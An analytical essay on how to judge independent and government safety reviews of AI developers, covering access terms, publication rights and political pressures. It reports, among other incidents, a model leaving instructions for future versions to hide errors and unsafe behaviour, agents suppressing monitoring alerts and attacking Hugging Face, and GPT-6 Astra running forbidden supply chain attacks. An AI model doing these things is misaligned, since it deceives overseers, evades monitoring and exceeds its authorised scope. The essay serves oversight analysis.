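Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on access. The six METR researchers it agreed to admit in October were to have roughly the same tools as its own risk assessment teams. None of the four assessors at OpenAI has terms like these, which come much closer to what both chief executives promised.

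METR has since assessed how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research, in a report released on 5 November. Boise State Public Radio reported that the assessment had raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds stronger AI by itself, and had prompted calls for new regulation. Anthropic itself has said publicly that Claude does a growing share of its research, so the topic was not secret. Still, the calls for regulation are some evidence that METR can publish findings with awkward consequences for its host.

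Faculty scores worse on independence because Anthropic pays it and has a joint business with Accenture. Its publication rights are also unclear, because it may be one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic reserves the right to approve. If it is, a favourable report from Faculty would add little to a reader's confidence, even if Faculty had good access.

The same questions therefore have quite different answers at one company. A reader who hears that "embedded evaluators" have examined Claude should find out which evaluators before relying on that statement.

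### What to conclude before the reports, and what to look for

Nobody has reported a result, so the announcements don't justify more confidence in any claim about the safety of OpenAI's models. The terms that Apollo and Transluce obtained are the main reason to be slightly more confident that OpenAI will face unwelcome findings. If the reports were favourable, it would be safest to give Apollo's the most weight, Transluce's a fair amount but only for released models, and Goodfire's very little. The weight given to METR's would depend on its publication rights.

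The reports may come out well after the assessments end. METR and Redwood finished their summer pilot on 11 August, and the public summary appeared about ten weeks later, on 22 October. If Transluce finishes in mid-January and publication takes as long, its report will come out around the end of March. By then, the follow-up assessment may already have begun.

**Apollo Research.** Readers should look for the names of the models, the dates covered and the share of internal sessions that Apollo searched. A favourable verdict would be much stronger if Apollo searched a random sample of unflagged sessions, and weaker if it saw only what the monitors had flagged or if OpenAI declined to attest to something important.

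The report should also address a known incident. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If Apollo concludes that the model's training didn't encourage subversion, it should explain how those instructions arose. If the agreed list of models leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, the report should say so.

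**METR.** The most useful figure would be the proportion of bad behaviour that OpenAI's monitors caught. METR could estimate this by searching the training run independently and checking how many of the cases it found OpenAI had already flagged. If METR found 40 cases and the monitors had flagged 30 of them, the estimate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The estimate would be too high if METR's search relied on the same warning signs as the monitors, because both would miss the same cases.

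The report should also explain how much of the reading METR left to AI. A large training run produces far more text than a few people can read, and the AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation made mistakes. The findings would be more reliable if people regularly checked the AI's work and published the error rate.

**Transluce.** In December, OpenAI published its own list of weaknesses in its alignment tests. It says it is still working to cover more realistic research work and longer interactions, and that models are getting better at spotting artificial situations. It also reported that models that scored better in tests tended to do better in real use. Surprisingly, though, models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

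Transluce's report would be weak evidence of a thorough review if it only repeated these admissions. It would be much better evidence if it identified a serious gap that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. The list of requests OpenAI refused is also worth checking. Two or three minor refusals would matter little, but a refusal to show the tests on which models did worst would undermine any favourable conclusion.

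**Goodfire.** A published failure that OpenAI hadn't already disclosed would make this assessment much more credible, as would a clear statement of who pays for the work and who controls publication. If Goodfire publishes only successes, readers will learn more about its technology than about the safety of OpenAI's models.

Court documents are a second source that may help readers check all four assessments. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and many of the incidents may have nothing to do with covert subversion. But if the documents describe an incident from a period that an assessor examined, readers can check whether the assessor's report mentions it.

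## How politics limits the judgement

California's lawsuit gives more people a stake in the results of the four assessments at OpenAI. A report from Apollo Research would help either OpenAI's lawyers or the state's, depending on whether it is favourable to the company. Anyone who calls such a report a sham therefore helps one side, even unintentionally, and perhaps also a rival developer or a politician who wants stricter laws.

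Calling a review a "sham" is also a stronger accusation than calling it "shielding". A reader can often tell from the published terms that a review would have ended favourably whatever it found, but "sham" implies that somebody planned that outcome, which outsiders rarely have evidence for. An evaluator who makes the accusation may lose access to models, an official may lose a job, and a small charity may face legal bills. Those with the most to lose will probably say less than they believe, so an evaluator's silence is only weak evidence that a review was sound.

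### Government institutes and their ministers

The UK and US governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech.

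The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its new mission included strengthening American competitiveness and checking foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name probably changed because President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", an order covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

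The institutes' international network, which has ten members, also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network now focuses on the science of measurement. The network's best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. This is understandable, because ten governments can agree more easily on how to run a test than on whether a model is safe. But an institute can therefore follow the guide exactly without ever saying what its results mean.

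A safety body can be renamed without its work changing much. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged that CAISI's core work had stayed largely the same under Trump. All five big American developers were voluntarily giving it early access to their models, under agreements that, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, "reflect CAISI’s directives from the secretary of commerce". CAISI therefore needs the goodwill of both the developers and the commerce secretary.

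CAISI lost much of its ability to speak publicly in 2026. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI policy and work closely together.

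PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that officials at the centre, CAISI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Security may justify some of this, since a detailed account of what a model can attack could help attackers. But CAISI used to publish as a civilian agency, and a complete halt also hides results that would be of no use to attackers.

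### How CAISI reports on Chinese and American models

CAISI's best-known public report, from September 2025, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that they trailed American models in performance and security, and that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

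CAISI's findings about American models have had much less publicity. In 2024, its predecessor and the UK's AISI published joint evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that by 2026, the developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This difference may reflect resources as much as politics, because AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

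At least one CAISI result appeared after the reported halt in June: a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which AISI published in July. It found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The finding is probably right. In a separate study that summer, AISI found that two other Chinese models were about four to seven months behind the closed frontier. It also found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, which is less flattering to American developers.

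A government can give a misleading picture with true findings if it publishes them selectively. Suppose an institute tests ten Chinese and ten American models and finds a serious flaw in four of each. If it can publish nine in ten of its findings about Chinese models but only one in ten about American ones, the public will learn of an average of 3.6 flawed Chinese models and 0.4 flawed American ones. Chinese models would then look nine times worse, though the institute found flaws equally often in both groups.

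Nobody outside the government knows the real rates. Some difference has an innocent explanation, because anyone can download an open Chinese model and publish the results, while an American developer shares an unreleased model in confidence. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. It could list every model it has tested, including those whose results it can't discuss, so that readers could see which results are missing.

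### The UK institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra

Government institutes can still criticise a powerful developer. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked off-limits software in a simulated security test, and more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It occasionally did so even after AISI had made the limits clearer.

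AISI also published reasons for caution. It had switched off safeguards that would normally block such attacks, and signs of a simulation may have changed the model's behaviour.

The finding was awkward for OpenAI, which had written in its safety documentation that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI based part of its case on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a hacking exercise. But someone who read only OpenAI's account would have missed the result from the hacking exercise.

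AISI has become more direct over time. In May 2024 it referred to the models it tested by colours such as Red and Purple, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. It now names them. AISI also didn't lose its access over the Astra report. OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and in December AISI reported that both Astra models had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run.

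This is good evidence that AISI can publish findings unwelcome to a developer, but weaker evidence that it could publish findings unwelcome to its own government. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and an alarming result was useful to the government at the time. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, says the prime minister saw the December findings before calling publicly for a clear line to keep AI under human control. A summit on AI safety at Buckingham Palace was due the same week.

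A year earlier, a reassuring message had suited the government better. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said developers were making "huge strides" on safeguards, while admitting in the same sentence that every system tested could still be bypassed. The institute's measurements may have been equally sound both times. It helps to read the institute's own report, including its caveats, before the minister's summary.

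The press can exaggerate as well. TRT Haber wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network in 5 hours 18 minutes for $50. That was presumably one of its fastest runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and reports that the network had no human defenders.

AISI has also had to report on one of its own cyber tests, during which AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 2026. OpenAI pointed out that only two of the 19 events involved its model, and that AISI had given the agents live internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. AISI acknowledged that its test design mattered and said it intended to have METR review the incident. Each body stressed facts that helped its own case, so it makes sense to read both accounts.

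### What evaluators and critics risk

METR takes no fees for its risk assessments, but in a passage quoted by NPR it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. Its donors create the opposite pressure, because they expect independence and might leave if its reports were too soft. The pressures are unequal because a developer can withdraw access at once, while donors may take years to notice a pattern of soft reports.

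Critics without access have less to lose by angering a developer, but they can still face legal pressure. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute and the policy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about a California AI safety bill, and accused the company of intimidation.

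OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had a commercial interest in harming the company. That was a reasonable question to ask of groups that had joined the dispute, and Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill.

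A small evaluator could conclude from OpenAI's subpoenas to the seven groups that criticising a developer may mean hiring a lawyer. This pushes reviews towards mild wording, even if OpenAI only meant to learn who was funding its opponents. In the subpoenas, OpenAI didn't accuse anyone of publishing a false review, and none of the groups was testing its models under contract.

### Governments with a stake in the verdict

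**The White House Accord.** Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed this one-page document with Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), companies are expected to monitor their models, commission independent assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

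Both the companies and the administration have a reason to want favourable reviews. The administration chose voluntary promises over regulation, so a series of unfavourable reviews would suggest that it chose wrongly. Evaluators might feel pressure in the other direction, because they will look foolish if they approve a company shortly before its next incident. The board committees could help if directors use them to demand fixes.

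A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, may eventually change these arrangements. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to make recommendations, including on how companies report breaches. The Director of National Intelligence leads the group, so more of the government's work on AI risk could become secret.

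The **Federal Trade Commission**, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into AI developers. An inquiry can make evaluators stricter, because they don't want to have praised a company that the agency later punishes. It can also make the company's lawyers fight harder over the wording of a report, because the agency might use the report as evidence.

California is suing OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the state appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

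Attorney General Rob Bonta has reasons to be severe. He is an elected official, and he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier in return for security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. If OpenAI broke those commitments, he will want to show that he enforces them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so Bonta's figure of 80 incidents does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

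The state also has a strong reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn a large state deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which gives his decision some extra weight but doesn't show that the allegations are true.

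The case could also discourage the openness that reviews depend on. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A company that sees its admissions quoted in court may publish fewer of them or insist on more redactions in an evaluator's report. Courts could reduce this problem by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly.

Other states have joined in, and both parties are involved. Bonta is a Democrat, but Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of suppressing safety warnings. Pennsylvania's attorney general, also a Republican, joined 15 states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face break-in. The announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI had "released" the model responsible, although most of the agents ran on an internal research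 model. Errors like this make an incident sound like a different kind of failure.

**The dispute with Anthropic.** In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the declaration "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were unresolved in May. The administration also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline. Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision, and that it came out of a struggle among people close to the president.

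An official who wanted to please the White House might therefore be too hard on Claude. But the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so it was not strict only with Anthropic. Dario Amodei signed the accord in September, which may mean relations have improved.

Burns was forced out of CAISI after White House officials became worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares to take the job. Readers who want cooling-off periods for evaluators can't consistently dismiss that worry. But keeping him out of reviews of Anthropic's models would have dealt with it, so removing him altogether looks more like part of the dispute.

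### Four safeguards against partisan scoring

Readers and critics have loyalties too. People who want regulation have a reason to find every voluntary review inadequate, while people with shares in a developer have a reason to find it thorough. Journalists also have funders to consider. Transformer, which argues for a stronger CAISI, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, and its article mentions an idea from one of the funder's managing directors. The argument may still be right, but knowing about these ties helps readers judge it.

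Four habits make it harder for a rater's loyalties to decide the result.

A rater should publish the completed table of indicators before calling a review genuine or shielding. A rater who gives the verdict first will be tempted to adjust the doubtful values to fit it. Where possible, the rater should score the terms before the report comes out, as with the four assessments at OpenAI.

**Raters should use the same table for every developer.** OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to working with it. A rater who marks OpenAI's arrangement as weak on publication rights must mark Anthropic's as weak too, unless a difference in the contracts justifies a better score.

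The same goes for government institutes. Up to late October 2026, the headlines on AISI's list of posts named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, but none from Google. One headline announced a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The absence of Google models may not be significant, because some posts cover several models without naming them in the headline. It is still fair to ask AISI about it, though a reader who distrusts only the American government would probably not think to.

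Someone can replace the names in a set of terms with "Developer A" and "Reviewer B" before the raters see them. A group can also measure its own bias. Suppose 40 people read the same contract, and half are told that the developer is OpenAI and half that it is Anthropic. If 14 of the 20 in the OpenAI group call the publication rights weak but only 7 of the 20 in the Anthropic group do, the results differ by 35 percentage points. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 64 points, but it excludes zero, which suggests the raters were judging the company as well as the contract.

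A judgement should describe the terms of a review rather than the motives behind them, because a plain description is easier to check than an accusation and harder to sue over. The accusations below are invented examples, shown beside real facts.

| Accusation | Description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is hiding its staff from Apollo. | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo can suggest others. |
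| Anthropic has bought a friendly auditor. | Anthropic pays Faculty, whose parent company has a joint business with Anthropic. |
| The White House has gagged CAISI. | Unnamed sources say officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. |

The descriptions are still critical, and a reader can draw strong conclusions from them. If evidence of a motive appears, such as an internal email, a critic should quote it and say how well it supports the accusation.

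### What the safeguards can't fix

Removing names often fails to hide the company, because the facts identify it. Anyone who follows the subject will recognise a developer whose agents attacked Hugging Face. In such cases, using two raters, as suggested earlier, may work better, especially if they have opposite loyalties.

A fair procedure also can't supply missing facts. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the government's tests are or whether they differ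 between companies.

Classified results are the hardest to judge. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and some findings about weapons or cyberattacks should stay secret. But a developer's claim that its model passed a classified government test should barely change a reader's confidence, even if the testers did excellent work. Had the test gone badly, the public would probably have heard the same claim or nothing at all. A committee of legislators from both parties could read the results and state publicly whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. Readers would still have to trust the committee, but members of opposing parties would have different reasons to object to a misleading summary.
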